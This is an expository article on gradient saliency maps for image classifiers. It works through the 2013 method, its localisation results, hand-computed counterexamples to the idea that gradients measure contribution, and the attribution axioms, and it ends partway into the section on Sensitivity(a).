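# Gradient saliency maps: why a local derivative fails the axioms for explanations

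## How a gradient saliency map is made, and what it was first used for

A gradient saliency map is a picture of how strongly each pixel of an image affects the output of an image-classifying neural network when the pixel changes by a very small amount. Bright points mark pixels where a slight change would move the output a lot, and dark points mark pixels where it would hardly move it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the method for deep image classifiers. It is the simplest of a large family of techniques that try to explain a single prediction by scoring the parts of its input. ("Saliency" here has a different meaning from the one in vision research on human gaze, where it refers to predicting which parts of a scene people will look at.)

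### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns one number for each class it can recognise. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied a network typical of the period. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and its output is one number for each of 1,000 classes. The layers between input and output do different things. A convolutional layer slides small learned filters over the image. The ReLU, the function max(0, z), then leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Some layers then keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood (max pooling), and the last few layers connect every unit to every unit of the layer before.

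The last of these layers yields a class score $S_c$ for each class $c$, also called a logit, which can be any real number. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The partial derivative of $S_c$ with respect to one pixel value is the rate at which the score changes when only that value changes slightly. If the derivative is 6, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.06. The list of all these derivatives at one image is called the input gradient, or raw gradient, and it measures only the score's local sensitivity to each pixel.

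Nudging the pixels one at a time would take 150,528 extra runs of the network. Backpropagation computes every derivative in a single backward pass by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input. Training uses the same algorithm to determine how to adjust the network's weights. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues to the pixels. At a ReLU, the derivative passes through unchanged if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass and becomes zero if it was negative.

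### A network small enough to do by hand

Take a network with three inputs, two hidden units and one class score:

$$a_1 = x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3, \qquad a_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 4x_3$$

$$h_1 = \max(0, a_1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, a_2), \qquad S = 3h_1 + 2h_2 + 1$$

Let the "image" be $x = (4, 1, 2)$. In the forward pass, $a_1 = 4 - 2 + 2 = 4$ and $a_2 = 4 + 1 - 8 = -3$. The ReLU keeps the 4 and replaces the −3 with zero, so $h_1 = 4$, $h_2 = 0$ and $S = 13$.

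The backward pass starts at the score, which changes by 3 for each unit of $h_1$ and by 2 for each unit of $h_2$. The 3 passes back through the first unit's ReLU because $a_1$ is positive, but the second unit's ReLU replaces the 2 with 0 because $a_2$ is negative. The gradient with respect to the inputs is therefore 3 times the weights of the first hidden unit, $3 \times (1, -2, 1) = (3, -6, 3)$. As a check, raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.01 lowers $a_1$ to 3.98 and the score to 12.94, a fall of 0.06, which matches the derivative of −6.

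People turn such a gradient into importance scores in several ways, and the ways do not agree even here.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the input | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Signed gradient | 3 | −6 | 3 |
| Absolute gradient | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Gradient × input | 12 | −6 | 6 |

The signed gradient keeps the direction: more of $x_2$ lowers the score. The absolute gradient discards the direction and keeps the size, and shown as brightness it is the saliency map, with $x_2$ twice as bright as its neighbours. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, which gives a first-order estimate of how far the score would fall if that feature went to zero. By that measure $x_1$ comes out on top. (For $x_3$ the estimate has the wrong sign: setting $x_3$ to zero raises the score to 17, because the second hidden unit switches on.)

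Zero is the baseline in that calculation, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. A black image is a common choice for photographs, but what zero means depends on how the pixel values are preprocessed. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images centred on zero, so an all-zero input corresponded to the average training image. With a baseline, a feature's contribution can be defined as the share of the difference between the network's outputs at the actual input and at the baseline that a method credits to that feature. The raw gradient has no baseline, so it cannot by itself measure contributions.

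An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, meant to measure how much each feature mattered for one prediction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define an attribution method as any function that takes a model and an input and returns one importance score per feature. They also point out that there are as many unknown scores as features and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many sets of scores fit until someone adds further requirements.

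### An earlier use of the gradient

Local gradients were used to explain single decisions before the 2013 paper. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009; journal version 2010), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues defined the "explanation vector" of a data point as the gradient of the class probability at that point. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows by how much. They related the idea to sensitivity analysis, the older statistical practice of perturbing something and recording the effect, and applied it to Gaussian processes and support vector machines.

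Their best evidence came from chemistry. They trained a classifier on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as inputs. They then computed explanation vectors for 4,512 other compounds. Nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations had positive gradients, and all five known to counteract them had negative ones. Because the gradients were computed separately for each compound, they could also show an exception. Epoxides, a group of substructures that generally makes molecules mutagenic, had gradients just below zero in almost all the steroids but positive gradients in almost all the other compounds that contained them. This agrees with an established immunity of steroids to epoxides. These results compare the gradients with known chemistry, so they test only indirectly whether the gradients reflect how the classifier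 works, though gradients unrelated to its workings would hardly have reproduced the pattern.

Baehrens and colleagues also described where the method fails. In one example, three clusters lie in a row and the middle one belongs to a different class. The probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero, even though the horizontal coordinate decides the class. Second derivatives recover the relevant direction in that case, but Baehrens and colleagues found that derivatives cannot give a meaningful explanation where the probability is flat over a whole region.

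### The argument of 2013

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of a given image $I_0$ by their influence on the score $S_c(I_0)$. They began with a classifier simple enough to need no explaining, a linear one:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image written as one long list of numbers, and each pixel value has its own weight in $w_c$. They wrote that in such a model it is easy to see that the magnitude of a weight defines the importance of its pixel.

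In a linear model, each pixel adds its weight times its value to the score, so a pixel whose value is zero adds nothing, however large its weight. The magnitude of the weight ranks pixels by sensitivity, while the product ranks them by contribution relative to zero. Using the magnitude as the measure of importance therefore already favors sensitivity over contribution in the linear case, before the method is applied to a deep network.

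A deep network is not linear, so the weights have to come from somewhere else. Simonyan and colleagues took them from the first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function near one point by the flat function that touches it there:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The weights of the linear approximation are the entries of the input gradient. They can be used to rank the inputs as in the linear case, but the approximation holds only near $I_0$. For the hand-worked network, the approximation is $3x_1 - 6x_2 + 3x_3 + 1$, which is exact as long as $a_1$ stays positive and $a_2$ stays negative.

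What remains is to turn the gradient into a picture. A colour pixel has three values and so three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute size:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{\text{channel}} \left| w_{ij,\,\text{channel}} \right|$$

If the derivatives for red, green and blue at a pixel are 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4, the map shows 0.9 there. It doesn't show which colour that value came from or whether the derivative was positive or negative. Each published picture is the average of ten such maps, computed on cropped and mirrored versions of the image. The researchers had trained the network themselves on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection. Making the maps required no further training and no annotation beyond the class labels.

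The same paper connects the gradient to an earlier visualisation technique, the deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus, which sends a unit's activity back through the layers to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the two procedures do the same thing at convolutional and max-pooling layers but differ at the ReLU. Backpropagation lets a signal through where the unit's input was positive in the forward pass, whereas the deconvolutional network lets it through where the returning signal is itself positive. In the hand-worked example both returning signals, 3 and 2, are positive, so the deconvolutional rule would pass both and give $(5, -4, -5)$ instead of the score's derivative, $(3, -6, 3)$.

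### Why scores and not probabilities

The 2013 maps differentiate the class score, although a user who asks why a network called something a dog presumably cares about the probability of "dog". Simonyan and colleagues explained this choice in a different part of their paper, where they generated an artificial image to make the network respond as strongly as possible to a class. An optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes, and they wanted the image to concern one class only. They also tried maximising the probability and found the results "not visually prominent". They then used class scores for the saliency maps without a separate argument.

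The algebra shows what is at stake for a map. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\nabla P_c = P_c \sum_k P_k \left( \nabla S_c - \nabla S_k \right)$$

so the gradient of a probability compares the class's own score gradient with those of all its rivals, weighting each rival by its probability. It also shrinks towards zero as $P_c$ approaches one. With two classes and a probability of 0.99, the factor in front of the difference is about 0.01. That factor is the same for every pixel and disappears when one rescales a single map for display, but it matters as soon as maps from several crops or images go into an average.

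Differentiating the score avoids both effects, but the resulting map can change while the probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observed that adding the same function of the image to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but adds that function's gradient to the gradient of each score. Adding $100x_3$ to every score of the hand-worked network changes its map to $(3, 6, 103)$ without changing any classification. They concluded that the gradient of an individual class score is meaningless on its own.

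Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, describe a related case in which a feature changes all the scores equally. If the hand-worked network has a second class with score $3h_1 + 5h_2$, then at $x = (4, 1, 2)$ the two scores are 13 and 12, and the first class has a probability of about 0.73. Both scores have the gradient $(3, -6, 3)$, so the gradient of the probability is zero. Small changes to the inputs change both scores equally and don't affect the decision, yet the saliency map of the first class has a bright spot at $x_2$. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer using probabilities, except with methods that suffer when gradients vanish, partly because only the gradient of the probability captures a feature's effect on the usual training loss for a correctly classified image.

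*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice between class scores and probabilities as still debated, and notes that most methods use scores. It analyzes Grad-CAM, a later technique that takes gradients at an internal layer of the network and produces a coarser heatmap. Its concern is the reverse of the 2013 worry: a heatmap for one class's score may highlight a region that belongs to another class, and the subtraction built into the probability removes that region. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based methods located the relevant region better with class scores. These methods also depended consistently on taking absolute values, which supports the other choice Simonyan and colleagues made. For a raw gradient map, the class score is a defensible default, but the map describes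 only the score, which can change without changing the network's decision.

### Finding the object

In addition to the Taylor argument, Simonyan and colleagues interpreted the derivative's magnitude as showing which pixels need the least change to affect the class score the most. This is a restatement of sensitivity. To raise the score of the hand-worked network by 1, one can lower $x_2$ by a sixth or raise $x_1$ by a third, and $x_2$ is brighter because it needs the smaller change. They then write, "One can expect that such pixels correspond to the object location in the image," but give no derivation. The definition of a derivative does not tie large values to the object, and a network that relied on the background could have its largest derivatives there. When they introduce their experiment, they state the expectation as fact, writing that the maps "encode the location of the object".

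The experiment was an entry in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, an annual image recognition competition. For the challenge's localisation task, entrants submitted five class labels per image and a rectangular box for each label (ImageNet, 2013). An image counted as correct if one of the labels was right and its box overlapped a true box by more than 50%.

To turn a saliency map, which is a scatter of bright points, into a box around the object, Simonyan and colleagues used GraphCut, an existing algorithm that divides an image into foreground and background by colour. They used colour because the map might pick out only the most discriminative part of an object, in which case thresholding the map would miss the rest. They sampled the object's colours from pixels above the 95% quantile of saliency, the brightest twentieth of the map, and the background's colours from pixels below the 30% quantile.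 They used the pixels in between for neither. GraphCut then assigned every pixel to the foreground or background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground. They repeated this for each of the five classes the network ranked highest.

The entry, which used no training boxes, had an error of 46.4%. The winner, New York University's OverFeat, learned from boxes drawn by people and had an error of 29.9%. A year earlier, on the same data, Simonyan and colleagues had entered a method that also learned from boxes, and its error was 50.0%. The improvement over their earlier method, despite using no boxes, is fair evidence that the brightest pixels of these maps fall on the object far more often than they would by chance.

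It is harder to tell how much the maps contributed to this result. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) lists two entries in the localisation task, with the saliency method second. It also gives the same network's classification error as 17.7%. A wrong label counts as a localisation error whatever the box, so roughly 29 of the 46 percentage points of localisation error must come from images with a correct label and a bad box. These are about a third of the images the network labelled correctly. Some of the improvement from 50.0% in 2012 to 46.4% may be due to better labelling, because the classifier changed as well as the method for finding boxes. The 2012 entry classified images with Fisher vectors, an older way of encoding image features, and a deep version of that approach that the same team entered in 2013 had a classification error of 23.1%. GraphCut also contributed to the result,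 and the paper reports no run without it.

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) later supplied the control that the challenge lacked. It compared localisation methods on a different network, GoogLeNet, with the true label supplied, so that only the box could be wrong. A box drawn from the raw gradient failed on 41.7% of images. A fixed box in the centre of the picture, covering half its area and drawn without using the network, failed on 46.3%, and a box around the whole image failed on 59.7%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 46.4% of 2013, which includes labelling errors. ImageNet photographs tend to have one large object in the middle, which helps the centre box, and the gradient beat it by less than five percentage points. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports significantly lower localisation errors than the 2013 method on the same network.

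All of these numbers measure how well a map agrees with a box that a person drew around an object. They don't measure whether the map shows what produced the class score, and a network can rely on something other than the object. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a dataset in which polar bears are the only class photographed in snow. A classifier could label every polar bear correctly by detecting the snow and ignoring the bear. An accurate map of that classifier would highlight the snow and fail the localisation test, which a misleading map that outlined the bear would pass.

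Zeiler and Fergus had also questioned whether their own network identified the object or merely used the surroundings. To test this, they slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball in view, the network's most probable label became "tennis ball".

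## What a first-order approximation leaves out

Simonyan and colleagues wrote that their linear approximation of the class score works "in the neighbourhood" of the image, but they did not say how large that neighbourhood is. Whether it includes a change as large as hiding a dog's face depends on the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion, which they dropped.

Let $x$ be the image and $d$ a change to it. The full expansion is

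$$S(x+d) = S(x) + \nabla S(x)^T d + R(d)$$

where $R(d)$, the remainder, is whatever the linear function misses. On a straight path from $x$ to $x+d$, the true score accumulates the slope at every point along the way, whereas the linear function keeps the slope it had at the start. The remainder adds up the differences:

$$R(d) = \int_0^1 \big[\nabla S(x+td) - \nabla S(x)\big]^T d \; dt$$

Suppose that the gradients at any two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the points. Mathematicians call such a gradient Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$. At fraction $t$ of the path, the gradient then differs from its starting value by at most $Lt\|d\|$, and integrating gives

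$$|R(d)| \le \int_0^1 L\,t\,\|d\|^2\,dt = \frac{L}{2}\|d\|^2$$

Halving the step halves the first-order term but quarters the error bound, so the gradient is reliable for small enough steps. For $x^2$, where $L = 2$, the error equals the bound. At $x = 3$ the slope is 6. For a step down to 2.9, the first-order estimate of the change is −0.6 and the true change is −0.59. For a step down to 0, the estimate is −18 and the true change is −9.

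Meaningful changes to an image move it a long way in pixel space. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing each of 150,528 pixel values by 0.01 moves the image a distance of about 3.9. Changing each by 0.5, which turns a mid-grey image black, moves it about 194, or 50 times as far. The bound on the error grows with the square of the distance, so it is 2,500 times as large.

The remainder also contains interactions between features. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, where the gradient is $(1, 1)$. Setting either input to zero changes the output by −1, which matches the first-order estimate. Setting both to zero also changes the output by −1, but the first-order estimate is −2. The difference of +1 is the product of the two input changes, $(-1) \times (-1)$. An attribution has only one number per feature, so a method must either drop this product or divide it among the features.

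### Exact up to a boundary

The bound does not cover ReLU networks, because the slope of max(0, z) jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and no finite $L$ works across the jump. ReLUs and max pooling divide the space of possible images into regions. Within a region, the same units are active and the class score is a linear function of the pixels, so the error is exactly zero until the image leaves the region, and then it starts to grow.

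The network we worked through by hand in the previous section has a score of 13 and a gradient of $(3, -6, 3)$ at $x = (4, 1, 2)$. In the table, $x_3$ decreases while the other two inputs stay fixed.

| $x_3$ | 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate of the score | 13 | 10.75 | 10 | 7 |
| True score | 13 | 10.75 | 12 | 17 |

Down to 1.25 the estimate has no error at all. There the second hidden unit switches on and the slope in $x_3$ changes from 3 to −5. For any straight path through such a network, the remainder is a sum over the boundaries it crosses:

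$$R(d) = \sum_k \Delta_k (1 - t_k)$$

Here $t_k$ is the fraction of the path covered at crossing $k$, and $\Delta_k$ is the change in slope there, with slope measured per full path. The path from $x_3 = 2$ to 0 has one crossing, at $t = 0.375$, where the slope changes from −6 to +10. The remainder is $16 \times 0.625 = 10$, the gap between 7 and 17.

No derivative at the starting point can reveal this. Inside a region the score is linear, so its second and higher derivatives are zero, and on the boundaries they do not exist. Second derivatives recovered the direction that the gradient missed in the three-cluster example of Baehrens and colleagues, but they cannot do so for the class score of a ReLU network. The forward pass does contain some information about it, which a saliency map discards. In the hand-worked network, the second unit's input is −3 and its weight on $x_3$ is −4, so the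 unit will switch on once $x_3$ has fallen by 0.75.

There is one long move for which the first-order estimate stays exact. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, consider ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that a unit adds to its weighted inputs. In such a network, halving every pixel value halves the score, and an image that fades evenly to zero stays in its region the whole way. The gradient × input scores then add up to the output:

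$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The hidden units of the hand-worked network have no biases, and its gradient × input scores of 12, −6 and 6 add up to 12, the difference between the network's output of 13 and its output of 1 at the all-zero input. But the 6 for $x_3$ has the wrong sign as an estimate of the effect of removing $x_3$ alone. The total is right because it describes shrinking all three inputs to zero together, so the individual scores can still be wrong. For functions outside this special class, Montavon and colleagues note that the higher-order terms are typically non-zero and that a first-order decomposition is only a partial explanation.

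### Four small functions

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 0.5$ the slope is 1, so the first-order estimate for a move to 0 is a change of −0.5, which is correct. At $x = 2$ the output is saturated. The slope is 0, so the estimate for the same move is no change, but the output falls from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example to show that gradients violate their axiom Sensitivity(a), which requires a non-zero score for a feature that alone changes the output. The violation depends on using a baseline of 0. With a baseline of 1.5, the output is 1 at both points, so a score of zero is correct.

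Smooth functions saturate too. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, the function $\sigma(5x)$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99995, a change of about 0.49995. At $x = 2$ its slope is about 0.00023, so gradient × input is about 0.00045, too small by a factor of about 1,100. The second derivative is not zero here, but adding the second-order term only raises the estimate to about 0.0027. The error bound is too loose to help. The slope of $\sigma(5x)$ changes by at most about 2.4 per unit of $x$, so the bound for this step is about 4.8, while the function's values all lie between 0 and 1.

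If the whole output saturates in this way, every derivative shrinks by the same factor, and rescaling the map for display undoes the shrinkage. Saturation changes the ranking of features when it affects some of them more than others. For example, in $\sigma(5x_1) + 0.01x_2$ at $(2, 2)$, $x_1$ contributes about 0.5 relative to zero and $x_2$ contributes 0.02, but the raw gradient gives $x_2$ a score 44 times that of $x_1$.

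Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, raised this problem for recurrent networks, which often use sigmoids as gates to control what the network keeps in memory. A fully open or fully shut gate has almost no gradient, even though its input can be very significant. They made the same point about inactive ReLUs. In their example, a network outputs 0.5 when both inputs are 0 and 0.1 when both are −1. The output drops because a hidden ReLU is active at the first point but inactive at the second, which also makes both derivatives zero at the second point.

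In a later paper, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, gave an example that larger steps do not repair. Their network has two inputs and, for non-negative values, computes

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2) = \min(i_1 + i_2,\ 1)$$

| | $i_2 = 0$ | $i_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $i_1 = 0$ | 0 | 1 |
| $i_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

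At $(1, 1)$ the gradient is zero. Deleting inputs one at a time also fails to show their importance, because setting either $i_1$ or $i_2$ to zero leaves the output at 1. The output falls to 0 only when both are removed. Since either input is enough on its own, every test that changes one input at a time gives both a score of zero. Zeiler and Fergus's sliding grey square could fail in the same way on a photograph of two dogs, if either dog were enough for the label. Methods that compare the input with a baseline, such as Shrikumar and colleagues' own DeepLIFT, can instead credit each input with half of the output.

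In all these cases the gradient understates an input's contribution. It can also greatly overstate it, as Shrikumar and colleagues show using a single ReLU with a bias of −10, $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x - 10)$.

| $x$ | 9.99 | 10.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0.01 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 10.01 |

The output barely changes between the two columns, while gradient × input jumps from 0 to about 10. At an input of 10.01, the input's score is a thousand times the output, and the bias needs a score of −10 for the scores to sum to the output. Montavon and colleagues found the same kind of jump in $\max(x_1, x_2)$. The gradient is $(1, 0)$ at $(3, 2.99)$ and $(0, 1)$ at $(2.99, 3)$, so all the credit moves from one input to the other although the output is 3 at both points. They propose measuring the continuity of an explanation method by the largest ratio of the change in its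 scores to the change in the input, which has no upper limit at a jump.

These functions refute the rule that a small gradient implies a small contribution, since one counterexample is enough. They don't show how often the rule fails in practice, because both the function and the point were chosen by hand. If a network's inputs always stayed below 1, for example, it would never reach the flat part of $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. In a large network, each pixel also affects the output score through many units, so its derivative is exactly zero only if the contributions along all paths are zero or cancel out. Distorted rankings, as in $\sigma(5x_1) + 0.01x_2$, are therefore probably more common than saliency scores of exactly zero.

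The papers that introduced the examples offer some illustrations from trained networks, but neither measures how often the problem occurs. Sundararajan and colleagues write that the flatness makes gradients focus on irrelevant features in practice, and cite a picture of a fireboat as an example. Montavon and colleagues moved a handwritten "2" from left to right across the input of a convolutional network trained on digits, and added up the gradient-based scores in each quarter of the image. These scores varied strongly, even though the network's output varied relatively little.

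### Sensitivity and contribution

The examples reflect the difference between what a small change to the input would do to the output and what produced the output. The gradient describes only the effect of a small change. Adding 7 to a function changes every output but no derivative, so the gradient alone cannot account for the output's value.

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) objected to maps built from derivatives at the image itself. They considered classifiers that decide by the sign of the output, where a positive value means the object is present and zero means complete uncertainty. An explanation should then account for how far the output is from zero. But the gradient need not point towards the nearby images where the output is zero. It may point in an irrelevant direction, or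 towards a peak where the classifier only becomes more certain of the same answer.

Their alternative was to expand the function around a different point, an image $x_0$ close to $x$ at which the output is zero. Pixel $i$ then gets the score

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_0)\,\big(x_i - x_{0,i}\big)$$

Bach and colleagues remarked that Simonyan and colleagues had used a derivative but left out the factor $x - x_0$ without giving a reason. That factor converts the slope into an amount of change in the output. Moving the point of expansion does not remove the remainder, however. Suppose a classifier computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ and classifies an input as positive when the output is above 0.5. The output equals the threshold at $x_0 = 0.5$, where the slope is 1. For an input of 2, the formula gives a contribution of 1.5, but the output exceeds the threshold by only 0.5. Using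 the gradient at the input instead gives a contribution of 0, which is too small.

Bach and colleagues' main proposal, layer-wise relevance propagation, avoids the Taylor expansion by passing the output back through the layers and dividing it among the units at each step. But Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 that its original rules reduce to gradient × input if all activation functions are piecewise linear and the rules count the bias terms. Anyone who reads gradient × input as a list of contributions is therefore still relying on how the output responds to small changes in the input. Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 paper counts the lack of a baseline as a limitation of pure gradients.

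Montavon and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis identifies the changes that would raise or lower the network's output for "car", but it leaves open the more basic matter of why the image counts as a car at all. A related overview, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017), describes a sensitivity heatmap as a guide to which pixels to change so that the image looks more or less like the predicted class to the system. Those pixels may not be the ones that led the system to predict that class.

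Contributions are also less well defined than gradients, because they depend on the choice of baseline. Bach and colleagues' zero-output image, an all-black picture and an average photograph can all give different answers. The gradient has the advantage of needing no baseline, because it measures how the output responds to small changes in the image rather than how much each pixel contributed.

### The same criticism in other sciences

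Scientists who model the climate, the economy or the spread of disease also need to know which inputs matter. Varying one input at a time while holding the others fixed is the most popular method, according to *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), which offers a geometric proof that it is inefficient. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) sets out the argument and counts derivatives among the one-at-a-time methods, even when an efficient algorithm computes them all together, as backpropagation does.

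Each combination of three inputs can be represented as a point in a cube with sides of length 1. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points reached lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube, which fills about half the volume. With ten inputs, the corresponding ball fills less than 0.25% of the volume, and the rest remains unexplored. Reaching a corner requires changing several inputs together, so a one-at-a-time analysis cannot detect interactions. For $\min(i_1 + i_2, 1)$, starting from $(1, 1)$, such an analysis misses the corner $(0, 0)$.

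Saltelli and colleagues accept local derivatives only for linear models, where the partial derivatives are the same everywhere and describe the model completely. For other models, they recommend global methods, which vary the inputs together or sample derivatives at many points. One global measure is the correlation ratio, the average share of the output's variance that fixing a given input would remove. If $i_1$ and $i_2$ vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each has a correlation ratio of 0.4 for $\min(i_1 + i_2, 1)$, and the remaining 0.2 of the variance comes from their interaction. The gradient at $(1, 1)$ is zero for both inputs.

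In the published version of the review, Saltelli and colleagues report that 42% of the highly cited papers they examined failed to explore the space of inputs properly. They also understand why changing one input at a time is appealing, because any change in the output must then come from that input.

The criticism applies only in part to saliency maps. Saltelli and colleagues want to know which uncertain inputs drive the output over their whole range, whereas a saliency map concerns one image. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and a user who asks about one photograph has little reason to explore them. The objection about interactions does apply, since explaining a single output by removing features also involves removing several at once.

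### Where the gradient is the right answer

The gradient correctly gives the effect of a small change to the input. Among all changes of a given small size, the one along the gradient raises the score the most, to first order. This holds exactly within a linear region of a ReLU network. Even a zero gradient is informative. At $x = 2$, the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ does not respond to small changes, which is useful to know when the input may contain small measurement errors.

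Measurement error also gives a natural meaning to the squared gradient, which Montavon and colleagues use as their sensitivity score. Suppose each input of the hand-worked network carries independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, small enough that no unit switches on or off. The variance of the score is then $0.01^2 \times (3^2 + 6^2 + 3^2)$, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.07. The input $x_2$ accounts for two thirds of that variance, and the other two inputs for a sixth each. For noise this small, the squared derivatives apportion the uncertainty in the output among the inputs, as Saltelli and colleagues ask of a sensitivity analysis.

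*Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (2018) defends derivatives on practical grounds. They are intuitive, the software that trains a network can easily compute them, and they can be aggregated to describe either a single prediction or the whole model. The paper correctly says that derivatives at one observation describe how the model behaves around it, but then calls this information particularly useful for understanding why the model produced its output for that observation. This second claim needs an argument about the remainder, and it fails for $\min(i_1 + i_2, 1)$ at $(1, 1)$.

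## The axioms, tested on raw gradients by proof and counterexample

Calling a zero gradient on $\min(i_1 + i_2, 1)$ a failure assumes a standard for good explanations. Axioms make that standard explicit by stating properties that importance scores should have for every network and every input. Showing that a method satisfies an axiom therefore requires a proof, but one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't.

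### From shared costs to pixels

The axioms come from economics. When several towns share a waterworks whose cost depends on how much water each draws, a cost-sharing rule divides the cost among them. If pixels replace the towns, pixel values replace the amounts of water, and the class score replaces the cost, the rule becomes an attribution method.

The best-known rule of this kind comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that, for players who can either join a group or stay out, exactly one way of dividing their joint payoff meets four conditions. The shares add up to the payoff, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this share, called the Shapley value, as the average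 amount a player adds over all possible orders of arrival. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, with zero representing absence, whichever feature arrives second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each feature arrives second in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2.

Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the idea to continuous quantities in 1974, and Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to deep networks in 2017. Sundararajan's group turned to axioms because they had found no convincing experimental test. One test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the class score drops, but the score may drop only because the altered pictures are unlike the training data. Another measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person drew around the object, but the network may also use pixels outside the box. In the group's picture of a cabbage butterfly, the attribution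 also marked the leaf, which the network may have used. They could not tell whether a bad result came from altering the data, a fault in the network or a fault in the attribution method.

An axiom avoids this problem because it concerns only the method. But a proof doesn't show how large or how common the errors are on real images.

### A method without a baseline

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, state the axioms for a function $A(x, x', F)$. It takes an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and one output $F$ of the model, and returns a score $A_i$ for each feature. Three versions of the gradient are candidates for $A_i$:

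$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x), \qquad \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)\right|, \qquad x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

None of these formulas contains the baseline $x'$, though gradient × input has an implicit baseline of zero. A defender of saliency maps can therefore object that the axioms presuppose a baseline and don't apply to a method without one.

The objection is right about completeness, which requires the scores to add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. If the scores don't depend on the baseline $x'$, their sum is the same for every $x'$, but $F(x) - F(x')$ changes with $x'$ unless $F$ is constant. So no method without a baseline can satisfy completeness, and the gradient is not unusual in failing it.

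A method without a baseline can, however, satisfy Sensitivity(a). One such method scores each feature by holding the others fixed, varying that feature over its whole range, and taking the difference between the highest and lowest outputs. The score is positive if any baseline value of the feature gives a different output from the one at the input. The gradient therefore fails Sensitivity(a) because it is local, not because it lacks a baseline. The other axioms either don't mention a baseline or, like symmetry, mention it only in a condition that the raw gradient doesn't need.

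One can also fully accept the objection and treat the gradient only as a measure of local sensitivity. Failing sensitivity(a) and completeness is then not a flaw, but the map no longer supports any claim about which pixels produced the score.

### Sensitivity(a)

If $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$, and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, then $A_i(x, x', F) \neq 0$.

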